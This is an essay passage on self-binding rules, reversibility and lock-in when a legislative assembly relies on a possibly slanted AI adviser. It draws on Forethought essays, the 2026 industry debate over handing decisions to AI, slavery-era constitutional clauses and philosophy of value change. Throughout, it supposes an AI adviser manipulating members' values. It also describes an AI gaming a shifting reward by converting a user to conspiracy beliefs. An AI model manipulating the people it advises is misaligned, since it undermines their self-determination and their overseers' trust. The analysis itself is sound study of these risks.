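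Space resources are a harder case. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a Forethought essay on early deals about the future, discusses hypothetical permits to capture part of the Sun's energy and tradeable titles to stars. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) A government could in principle take such titles back, but distributing property can have effects that are hard to reverse. The essay cites Russia, which gave all its citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely wealthy.

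The physical limit comes later. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), also published by Forethought, gives the example of independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions, which might make worldwide coordination permanently impossible. An assembly could therefore allow short leases and small missions, and save its strictest binding for the decision to send the first settlers who could not be called back.

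### Handing decisions to AI

A permanent transfer of decision-making power to AI is the clearest case for a binding, because the people who made it might have no power left to reverse it. In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about handing over decisions. Mills (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that humans would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and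 that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at other companies rejected the idea of a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

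Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already attacked what he called the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard. He adapted the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*. He argued that people in the industry think AI will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments, whether or not they think this is good. He told his audience that he despised this consensus, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But he conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

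Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

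Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their own position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

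The public positions of Amodei and his rivals are closer than the argument suggests. They all oppose government by AI, and they all sell products that take over human tasks. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it doesn't exactly match the distinction between what can and can't be reversed. A city can take driverless cars off its roads, but this gets harder once few residents know how to drive. A parliament could let AI set next year's budget and take the power back afterwards. In deciding what to bind, the most important consideration is whether people keep the ability to withdraw a power, and none of these statements explains how they would keep it.

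### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Advanced AI could also make ordinary laws much harder to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Past regimes fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or their own soldiers rebelled. An institution staffed by AI systems could avoid most of these dangers. It could store its founding values in AI minds, ask them about situations the founders had not foreseen, and keep error-corrected copies in many places. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy that had no chance to drift from those values. It could also ask many copies with different experiences and follow the majority.

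The argument is about what is feasible, not what anyone will do. It assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the values they intend, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Under those conditions, people could choose whether to make a law permanent.

The reversibility test applies to bindings as well as to the decisions they restrict. Most constitutions do not last long, so unamendable clauses have rarely been as permanent as their drafters hoped. But a machine guardian ordered to stop anyone from ever re-engineering wild species might do so for a million years. By this test, people should also bind themselves against giving it that order.

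*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would leave room for moral learning, but a persuasive adviser could still change the institution by influencing how people vote and reflect.

### When people can no longer go back, or no longer want to

A series of reversible steps can add up to something nobody can reverse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states. As AI replaces human labour and thought, controls such as voting and consumer choice lose some of their force, without any single moment of takeover. If a government hands over 20 tasks one by one, and each transfer has an independent 5% chance of becoming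 irreversible, the chance that it can still reverse them all is 36%.

A binding that applied to each transfer separately would probably allow all 20. The assembly could instead limit the total, or require officials to take the tasks back for a month every year. Taking them back would be expensive, but it would show whether people could still do the work.

People may also keep the ability to reverse a decision but lose the wish to. In the original example, the programme was only 50% likely to be good. If members could stop it, and always ended a bad programme after five years and never ended a good one, its value would be 0.425. If they failed to end a bad one more than about 30% of the time, its value would be negative. If the adviser persuaded them to keep a bad one 60% of the time, its value would be −0.43.

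*AGI and Lock-in* covers this danger by defining a feature of the future as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out, even if someone still has the power to change it. The reversibility test should likewise consider whether people are likely to reverse a mistake, as well as whether they could. The members could write down beforehand which results would end a reversible programme, such as a certain number of deaths from starvation, so that stopping it would not depend on what they wanted by then. This binding is light, but it applies to a reversible decision, so the proposal to leave all such decisions unbound goes too far.

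### Offers that expire

Option value favours waiting because information usually improves a decision. But some agreements are possible only while nobody has the information. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Racing is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to split the total and take 5,000 each.

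If they wait until everyone can see that the United States has a 99% chance of winning, then by the same calculation it would accept no less than about 9,120 units, leaving China at most 880. Once the result is certain, the winner has nothing to gain from a deal. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one person deciding alone, and here the information removes the other side's reason to agree.

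A rule against all irreversible commitments would prevent this treaty, even though the treaty would leave the world with more than one centre of power and so more chances to correct mistakes. The essay admits that people might make such deals before they are wise enough, and that enforcement would be difficult. It suggests safeguards such as letting a future AI model void a deal that was unwise when it was made, or capping what anyone can stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If the worry is persuasion, the cap looks safer because it limits the damage without relying on an AI's judgment.

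An adviser could try to get round a binding by insisting that an offer was about to expire. The members could then ask whether the gain depends on nobody yet knowing the outcome. The treaty's gain does, but a good wildlife programme would still be good after the island trials. Waiting can also do other irreversible harm, such as when a species dies out in the meantime, and the OECD makes a similar point about global warming. The members would have to weigh that harm directly.

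### Who decides what can be undone

Reversibility comes in degrees. The OECD notes that a forest may grow back on cleared land and look much like the old one but have a different ecology, and that people may one day recreate extinct species. An adviser could argue that the wildlife programme is reversible because laboratories have stored the predators' DNA. Members might well accept this argument, and a binding they had limited to irreversible decisions would then no longer apply.

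Using the earlier numbers, approving the programme now is worth 0.77 if the members could stop it and 0.20 if they could not, while waiting is worth 0.76 either way. They should therefore approve it now only if they are more than 98% sure that it is reversible. The threshold is so high because waiting five years loses little of the benefit when it lasts a century. If the benefits lasted ten years, the members would need to be only about 67% sure.

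Both figures assume that the wait reveals the truth, but they support treating doubtful cases as irreversible when delay does little harm. The members could also require anyone who claimed that stored DNA made the programme reversible to demonstrate this first, by altering the predators on one island and then bringing back the original population. Restoring the population would not undo the harm to animals that had lived and died in between, so the members would have to decide at the first session whether such harm counts.

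### Temporary constitutions

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests a way to decide large questions without making the decisions permanent. He imagines that the country leading in AI calls a global convention once human-level AI exists. Delegates get one month to write a constitution on issues such as space resources and AI rights. Countries might accept a month of deliberation even if they would never accept centuries of it. The delegates could adopt a constitution that lasts only a year before they renegotiate it. If a year proved too short for reflection, they could agree on another temporary arrangement, so the process would take only as long as needed.

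The same essay warns that short periods of entrenchment can grow into long ones, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure another 20, and then another 40. If each term kept doubling, ten terms would last 10,230 years in total, even if nobody had planned beyond the first. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to make an institution permanent.

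Both processes work by extending a temporary arrangement, so a short term is not a safeguard if those in power can use it to secure the next one. A temporary constitution would be safer if only people outside the government could renew it, and if no renewal could last longer than the previous term. It would also have to forbid irreversible acts while it was in force, since one year would be enough to launch settlers into space.

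Frequent renegotiation has its own problem. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that a party that has grown stronger will demand better terms when an agreement runs out, and that both sides may race for a good bargaining position beforehand. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, when the value of the continent's resources might be clearer. With the review so far off, the signatories had little reason to manoeuvre for it in the early years, but if AI were advancing quickly, one side could become dominant within 30 years.

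MacAskill considers it an advantage that delegates would have much better AI advice at each renewal. They would decide better each time if the advice is honest, but if it is slanted, each renewal gives a more capable adviser another chance to persuade them. In that case, they would need to deliberate at least partly without the adviser.

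## Binding the procedure of reflection or binding its conclusions

A rule that makes delegates deliberate partly without their adviser restricts how they reach a conclusion without excluding any conclusion. A ban on re-engineering wild species does exclude a conclusion, but leaves delegates free to deliberate however they like. Procedural rules determine who is heard, which advisers delegates may consult, and the order and pace of the steps towards a vote. Thresholds and delays are also procedural, because they can apply to a proposal regardless of its content.

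### The same campaign against two rules

Suppose the assembly considers one rule of each kind at its first session. The procedural rule would require members, before any vote on an irreversible programme, to spend as much time with a second adviser, from another company, as they had spent with the first. The second adviser would argue against whatever the first had recommended. The rule on conclusions would forbid re-engineering wild species.

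As before, the first adviser makes its case for a year, and 150 of the 200 members come to want the programme. Their votes make no difference under the ban, but under the procedural rule the programme loses its majority if the second adviser changes the minds of 50 of them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation with AI won over 48% of people who had opposed a proposal. At that rate, the second adviser would change 72 minds and the programme would fail with 78 votes, though people who have held a view for months may be harder to persuade.

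But the second adviser might do just as well against a good programme. If the first adviser were then allowed to reply, it could win over 59 of the 122 opponents at the same rate and the programme would pass with 137 votes, so the result would depend on which adviser spoke last.

The members would do better to have the two advisers answer each other in front of them and to restrict both to accurate information. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the accuracy restriction made models far worse at promoting conspiracies. In the earlier example, the programme was as likely to be good as bad, and the adviser convinced members of a good one 90% of the time and of a bad one 60% of the time. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the expected benefit without a binding was 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 and the expected harm was 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.90, for a net value of −0.45. Suppose the stricter rule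 lets through four fifths of the good changes that members would otherwise adopt and one fifth of the bad ones. The value then rises to 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.90 = +0.18, compared with 0 under the ban. But if the advisers share a slant, so that four fifths of the bad changes also get through, the value is −0.36 and the ban is better.

The two rules also differ in how they cope with other aims that the first adviser might have.

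| What the first adviser wants | Two opposed advisers | Ban on re-engineering |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful programme | It fails if the rebuttals work | It fails |
| A beneficial programme | It passes if its case survives the rebuttals | It fails |
| Something nobody foresaw, such as sterilising every predator | Members hear the case against it | The ban may not cover it |
| No help for wild animals | Members hear the case for helping | The adviser gets part of what it wants |

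### Whether fixing a procedure is self-binding

The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that people need fixed procedures to make any collective choice, so rules that restrict a people also create its power to act. Two hundred people in a room cannot decide anything until they have agreed on how to decide, and if every losing side could demand a new voting rule, no vote would settle anything. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, quotes Holmes's summary: "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands." Holmes's *Passions and Constraint* (1995) extends the argument to governments, which can become more effective when a constitution limits officials' arbitrary powers.

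This is a good argument for having procedures, but it gives little support to a ban on re-engineering, since the assembly could function well without one. Holmes also defends some restrictions on content, which need a separate justification. *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* (Consani, 2015) reports that Holmes compares constitutional limits to putting an alarm clock across the room and thinks public life can benefit from keeping extremely divisive issues off the agenda.

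Sánchez-Cuenca adds that even an indispensable kind of rule need not be hard to change. Nobody feels less free for having to follow the rules of chess, and nobody has to entrench them, because players have no incentive to depart from them. Political procedures do need protection, because they always favour some people over others, so somebody would always gain from changing them.

Waldron replies that Holmes has described something other than self-binding. As Kis reports the objection, Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular act, whereas a community that settles how it will vote is making a "procedural pre-decision" and will accept whatever result the procedure produces. Waldron also thinks that the people who live under procedures should be able to revise them. Consani quotes his remark that "everything is up for grabs in a democracy", including democratic rights, if people disagree about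 it in good faith.

Kis concedes that Waldron would be right if the procedures were equally good, since choosing one would then be like choosing which side of the road to drive on. But if one procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions, people who commit themselves to it are also trying to prevent the decisions that only the worse procedure would allow. They can do this without naming those decisions in advance or expecting anyone to become irrational. After a year with the first adviser, the 150 members might reasonably feel that they have heard enough. The procedural rule would still make them listen to the second adviser, on the grounds that assemblies decide better after hearing both sides.

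That claim needs independent evidence. When Kis defends elected parliaments, he points out that Condorcet's theorem assumes voters stay equally competent as their number grows, but one voter among millions has very little reason to study an issue. The resulting mistakes often don't cancel out. For example, taxpayers who see the benefits of public services more clearly than the costs will tend to want more services than they would if they saw both equally clearly.

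The assembly could collect evidence of this kind about its own procedure. It could split its members at random into two groups of 100 and have them hear the advisers in opposite orders. If support for the programme differed between the groups by more than about 14 percentage points, the order of speaking was probably influencing the result. The assembly could also test several procedures on factual questions whose answers the organisers knew. A procedure that did badly on the factual questions would be hard to defend, though one that did well might still do badly on moral questions.

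### Why people who disagree could accept a procedure

The ten members who supported the programme from the start would have had little reason to accept a ban on it. They could have accepted a rule that gave both sides a hearing, and so could the 190 who opposed them. Kis thinks a good procedure also gives people a reason to accept losing. If the procedure is at least as likely to get things right as any practical alternative, the losers have evidence that the others meant to treat them as equals. If the majority had passed over a better procedure that would have blocked its decision, the losers could suspect that the majority chose the worse one to get the result it wanted.

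American constitutional law has a well-developed version of this idea. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, Ely (1978) defended the Supreme Court under Earl Warren (1953–1969) against the charge that it had imposed its own values on the country. He argued that the court had mostly protected the process by which Americans choose their values. He built on a footnote to a 1938 judgment suggesting that judges should look harder at laws that obstruct the political channels through which people could repeal bad laws, and at laws that target minorities whom prejudice prevents from defending themselves politically. Ely thought judges were well placed to do this because they are experts on process and stand outside politics.

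A guardian with a similar job in the assembly would check whether every member had heard the second adviser and whether anyone had shut out a critic. It could usually tell from attendance records and transcripts, without an opinion about predators. That would meet much of Waldron's objection about judges' discretion, though the guardian might still have to decide whether the second adviser had argued as well as it could. It is less clear that the guardian should be a court. *The Ghost of John Hart Ely* (Doerfler and Moyn, 2022) disputes both of Ely's assumptions about judges, that they protect minorities better than legislatures do and that they police the democratic process better.

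Ely also observed that the few attempts to freeze particular values in the US Constitution had ended in repeal, either openly or through strained interpretation. The ban on alcohol was added in 1919 and repealed in 1933. Sánchez-Cuenca describes an ordinary law that Congress passed in 1985 to balance the budget by 1991. Congress exempted important programmes and later changed the schedule, and the deficit in 1991 was 265 billion dollars. Ordinary laws are easy to evade, so this case is weak evidence about entrenched clauses, but it does show that people who bind themselves to a result may become unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires.

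MacAskill's viatopia applies a similar idea to a whole civilisation. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of his essay, MacAskill (2026) compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers heading for higher ground, where they can look around before choosing a destination. His precise definition is demanding, since it requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Giving everyone a fair hearing would not be enough unless it also tended to lead to good outcomes, so his standard is close to Kis's.

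In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asks why people who can't describe utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The best answer is probably that they can test some procedures without knowing what utopia looks like, as the assembly could by reversing the order of its advisers.

### Where a procedure is not enough

Critics of Ely, including the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, objected that his approach also depends on contested values. Ely's own account of people without a vote illustrates the problem. Early American courts protected out-of-state merchants by forbidding states to tax their goods more heavily than local ones. The judges didn't have to decide how high a fair tax was, because local voters would object to a high tax on themselves. Ely calls this "virtual representation".

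Wild animals have no vote either, but nobody can protect them in this way without first deciding how their interests compare with people's. Members would be under great pressure to approve the programme if the law had to treat a gazelle's suffering like a human's, but they could easily ignore that suffering if nobody spoke for the gazelle. The assembly would also have to decide whether somebody should speak for the lions. Even choosing who gets a hearing therefore means taking a position on the question the hearing is supposed to settle.

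Rules about good argument are not neutral either. MacAskill wants collective debate in which better arguments win over time, but Wei Dai, another commenter on his essay, replies that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Many members first rejected the programme because it struck them as arrogant. Someone would have to decide whether the second adviser should develop that reaction into an argument or leave it out as a prejudice.

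A strong persuader could also win without breaking any procedural rule. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the more people need an institutional commitment, the less likely it is to solve their problem. He cites James Madison's worry that representatives under voters' close control would pass on the voters' passions, which is why Madison wanted a more distant Senate. Members who are easily led will remain so during the hearings. If the first adviser has already taught them what to think of every objection, the second may change very few minds.

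Some conclusions are so dangerous that even a good procedure is not safe enough. With the expected benefit of 0.45 and expected harm of 0.90 used above, a procedure that lets through four fifths of the good changes is better than a ban as long as it lets through less than 40% of the bad ones. If a bad change did 100 times as much harm as a good one did good, instead of three times, the expected harm would be 30 and the limit would fall to 1.2%, so the procedure would have to stop almost 99 in 100 bad changes. No experiment on AI persuasion suggests that any procedure could do that. A rule about conclusions has also clearly succeeded in at least one case. The US Constitution has banned slavery since 1865, except as punishment for a crime, and the country is better off for not treating the question as open.

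### A fixed procedure with a short list

In Consani's extreme cases, each pure position gives an odd result. Holmes's theory would have to call even a monarchy democratic if it protected everyone's rights and welfare, and Waldron's would have to call it democratic when a majority decides to take away a minority's rights. A mixed design can avoid both results by fixing a procedure and excluding a few conclusions while leaving most open. Viatopia is mixed in this way because MacAskill's list includes both a very low risk of catastrophe and better ways of deliberating.

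Every item on the assembly's list would restrict people who might have learned something, so each should meet strict conditions. The excluded act should be irreversible, and its possible harm so large that any available procedure would let through too many bad decisions. Members on both sides of the original dispute should accept the reason for excluding it before they consult the adviser. A guardian should be able to recognise the act without deciding whether it is right. If the exclusion turns out to be a mistake, people should still have another way to get most of the act's benefits.

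| Possible item | Too harmful to leave to a procedure? | Would both sides accept it? | Can a guardian recognise the act? | Is there another way to get the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the assembly's votes for good | Yes, since no later vote could correct it | Probably | Yes | Yes, such as a suspension with a fixed end |
| Permanently taking the vote from some members | Yes, since they could not vote to get it back | Probably | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
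| Re-engineering wild species | Not on the estimates used here | No | Usually | Perhaps not |
| Anything "against nature" | It depends on the act | No | No | It depends on the act |

Another advantage of the two items that protect the assembly's votes is that they could be legitimate whoever wrote them. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, argues that political rights such as the vote are democratic because of their content, however they came into force. Japan's postwar electoral law, for example, is democratic even though the country was under American occupation. Other rights, such as the right not to be tortured or the right to a clean environment, are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them. The assembly's members should therefore choose any further exclusions themselves, after a full hearing.

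It would be hard to keep the list short. González-Ricoy describes an intermediate group of rights that democracy may need to work, such as public schooling and freedom from arbitrary arrest, and notes that people disagree about where this group ends. A member who wanted to exclude the wildlife programme could argue that nobody deliberates well in a world without wild predators. If that argument were enough to put something on the list, almost any strongly held opinion would qualify.

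Under these conditions, the ban on re-engineering wild species should not be on the list. The programme is irreversible, but members disagree about whether it is wrong, and a ban could leave animals suffering with no other remedy. The assembly could instead require a hearing with opposed advisers and trials on a few islands before any vote on the programme. It would have reason to reconsider the ban if the trials suggested that a failed programme could make whole ecosystems collapse, because the possible loss might be too large to leave to any procedure.

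## Whether binding blocks moral learning

Even a short list of exclusions can keep a mistake in place. People bind the convictions they feel surest of, and respectable people were sure of many of the worst moral errors in history. If the assembly's members are wrong about wild animals, a ban does the most harm once most of them have realised their mistake, because only then would they act differently without it. The animals that go on suffering had no say in the ban. The members can't excuse themselves by saying they only meant to resist persuasion, since people who benefit from an injustice often see the arguments against it as agitation.

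### How American politicians protected slavery

The draft constitution debated in Philadelphia in August 1787 would have barred Congress from ever prohibiting the import of slaves. A committee suggested ending this protection in 1800, and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina got the convention to extend it to 1808. The delegates later agreed that three quarters of the states could amend the constitution. John Rutledge, also of South Carolina, refused to leave slavery to "the States not interested in that property and prejudiced against it". The delegates satisfied him by making the clause unamendable until 1808, as the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* recounts. Rutledge was guarding against other people's judgement, which he had already dismissed as prejudice.

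In March 1807 Congress voted overwhelmingly to ban the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day the clause allowed. But the delay did terrible harm. When South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803, after every state had stopped importing slaves, Congress had no power to forbid it. Traders hurried to buy people before the deadline. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *African Passages, Lowcountry Adaptations* estimates that Charleston traders acquired about 70,000 Africans between 1804 and 1807. The Equal Justice Initiative, a civil rights organisation, puts the number at more than 40,000 between 1803 and 1807.

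The House of Representatives later tried to stop the argument itself. In May 1836 it voted 117 to 68 to automatically set aside every petition about slavery, according to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. The House would not read the petitions aloud, print them or send them to a committee, and from 1840 it refused even to accept them. This "gag rule" restricted what members heard rather than how they could act on it. Northern Democrats supported it because they thought the petitions were inflammatory and a threat to the Union, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress*. People who want to shield an assembly from a persuasive adviser could give much the same reason.

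Abolitionists kept sending petitions. The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* counts more than 130,000 in 1837–38 just for abolishing slavery in Washington. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, argued that stifling petitions was wrong whatever one thought of slavery. More Northern members came to agree as antislavery feeling grew in their states, and in 1844 the House repealed the rule by 108 votes to 80. Repeal needed only a simple majority, which could form because the rule had silenced debate only in the House, while voters kept hearing the case against slavery.

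In February 1861, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in a state. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two thirds it needed (National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020)). Abraham Lincoln, who opposed slavery on moral grounds, did not object to it in his inaugural address (Contextus' *Corwin Amendment (1861)*). Too few states ratified it, in part because seven slave states had already seceded. After four years of civil war, the states instead ratified an amendment that abolished slavery.

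If the Corwin Amendment had taken effect, people who had changed their minds about slavery would have had to repeal it, get around it or break the law. The 1808 clause did comparatively limited damage because its supporters had to accept an expiry date. An assembly that insists on a ban should therefore set an expiry date, though this does nothing for those who suffer before then.

These cases prove that bindings can protect a great wrong, but we can't infer from them how often that happens, since people remember them because everyone now knows slavery was wrong. The politicians who wrote these bindings also stood to gain from the result. The assembly's members have less to gain from leaving predators alone, although doing so spares them the burden of helping.

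### By what right the earlier self rules

Even if the members had no selfish motives and really were binding themselves, they would need some authority over the people they later become. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives the example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist who intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". Parfit thinks she could plausibly feel bound by the promise even when her middle-aged husband asks her to break it.

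The nobleman's request runs into a problem whether or not the older man is the same person. If he is, he would normally be free to release his wife from a promise she made to him. If he isn't, the young man is giving away someone else's property. The wife might still keep her promise, as people keep promises to the dead, but she would be siding with one person against another. She also has no way to tell whether her husband has grown greedy or has learned from experience, for example that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. The best reason to hold him to the document is probably that the peasants need the land, and that reason applies whichever self is deciding.

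The legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser debated a similar question about dementia. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) retells their central case. Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, could not remember her carers' names and listened to the same songs again and again, but she was remarkably happy. Dworkin thought that if, years earlier, she had refused life-extending treatment in the event of dementia, doctors should follow her instructions. He gave more weight to "critical interests" in how one's life goes as a whole than to "experiential interests", such as enjoying music. Margo could no longer make decisions that expressed a coherent character, so he thought that others should respect her "precedent autonomy" by following the decisions she had made when she could.

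Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people do not plan their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin supposed. People who sign advance directives also tend to know little about what dementia will be like for them, and if the directive is followed, a patient who is enjoying her life now would die.

Dworkin's argument is perhaps the best defence of an earlier self's authority, but it doesn't apply to the assembly. Precedent autonomy matters only when a person can no longer make new autonomous decisions, and the 150 members who want the wildlife programme still can. Dresser's point about ignorance does apply to them, since they knew little about wild animals when they wrote the ban.

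Sergeant goes further and argues that it doesn't matter how a patient's values changed. The bioethicist Karin Jongsma had objected that patients with dementia lose their old values without choosing to, so their new ones deserve less weight. Sergeant answers with the case of Carl, who refuses future treatment because he remembers his grandmother's dementia. A car crash then wipes out that memory. Carl is still competent, no longer has the fear, and says so. His doctor should obviously listen to him, although he did not choose the change. Sergeant points out that few of us choose our values anyway, since we get them from parents, schools and chance meetings, and argues that they count because we affirm them.

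When an accident or illness changes someone's values, the fact that they affirm the new values seems enough to answer objections to the change. But if affirming a value were always enough, a company could secretly drug the members of a programme until they loved it, and nobody could object on their behalf.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why neither self is a good judge. She imagines someone who could become a vampire, and whose friends have all done it and recommend it. The person can't know beforehand what it would be like, and the friends' approval is little help because becoming a vampire changes what one likes. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, and suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The members could ask themselves this before consulting the adviser. Unlike prospective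 parents, though, they would also be deciding for animals that had not agreed to the experiment.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who deliberately try to acquire values they do not yet grasp. A student might take a music class because she senses something in classical music that she can't yet hear. Her reasons are "proleptic", meaning they rest on a value she expects to understand only later. Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that such a person needs mentors, although none of them can do the work for her. An AI adviser might be an excellent mentor, and members who suspect they have overlooked something about animals need one. If they refuse to let advice change them, they give up this kind of learning. But the student had at least some idea of what she was seeking, whereas a slanted adviser could lead members to adopt values none of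 them had sought and then tell them they had been seeking those values all along.

### Whose values an AI should follow

The researcher Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Machine guardians could prevent legitimate changes. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good. Someone who learns to love jazz by going to concerts out of curiosity has changed legitimately, because they directed the process and could have stopped at any point. Someone conditioned by a cult with drugs and psychological pressure has not. Someone who got hooked on jazz through a recommendation algorithm falls in between. The assembly's members chose their adviser and could have stopped consulting it, but that is reassuring only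 if the adviser had not also influenced whether they wanted to stop.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for a formal rule. In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, but each later one scores +100 by his new values. An AI that scores each moment by Bob's values at that moment has a positive total by the third exposure, so it converts him. The table gives the eight standards they compared.

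| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Their final values | The AI gets even more freedom to change them |
| Their initial values | These can become locked in |
| The values they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those |
| Their values at each moment, with no influence on those values | Often the AI can only do nothing |
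| Their values in the next moment only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One privileged set of values | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of values they could come to hold | Often the AI can only do nothing |

Following initial values can even be bad for the person who held them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. They also show that the AI's influence can look welcome when the same numbers are given a different story. A formula that uses only what people want before and after a change therefore can't distinguish manipulation from education.

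Lang asks the same question about a personal AI adviser that helps people live by their own values. When a user disowns an earlier ideal, the adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to it, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she now says. Lang rejects both as fixed policies because a vegetarian who starts eating meat may have changed her mind or may be making excuses. Lang wants the adviser to discuss the change with her, ask what caused it, and demand better reasons if the change is sudden, large and poorly explained.

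This is sensible advice for an adviser with no slant of its own. But the assembly's views shifted gradually over a year, and the members have plenty of reasons for them, so they would pass easily. A slanted adviser could also demand better reasons only for the changes it disliked. Lang recognises that an adviser may implant the values it claims to find, and proposes that it default to cautious, unemotional forms of influence. That would help, but someone else would have to check that the adviser did this.

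### Testing the marks of legitimate change

Since no formula works, an assembly might look for outward signs that a change was legitimate. Four signs are obvious candidates, and each should be tested against a persuader far more skilled than any human.

One standard requires people to approve of the change both before and after it. A strong persuader can produce the later approval at will, so only the earlier approval protects people. If they must approve the new conclusion in advance, they can't learn anything that they would now reject. Under that rule, for example, a slaveholder who rejected emancipation would never have had to free anyone. If they need only approve a procedure in advance, the persuader can influence them while following it. Carroll and colleagues' last standard is stricter. It requires the AI's conduct to be no worse than inaction by any set of values the person could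 reach. A more persuasive AI can bring about more sets of values, including some by which almost any action would be worse than inaction, so fewer actions would meet the standard as AI became more persuasive.

Surviving informed criticism is a better sign that a view is sound. Defenders of slavery who needed a gag rule showed little confidence that their view would survive debate. However, a superhuman persuader could defend a false view against every human critic and prepare its listeners for each objection. Survival is much stronger evidence when the critics have equally capable help and the members have to answer without their adviser.

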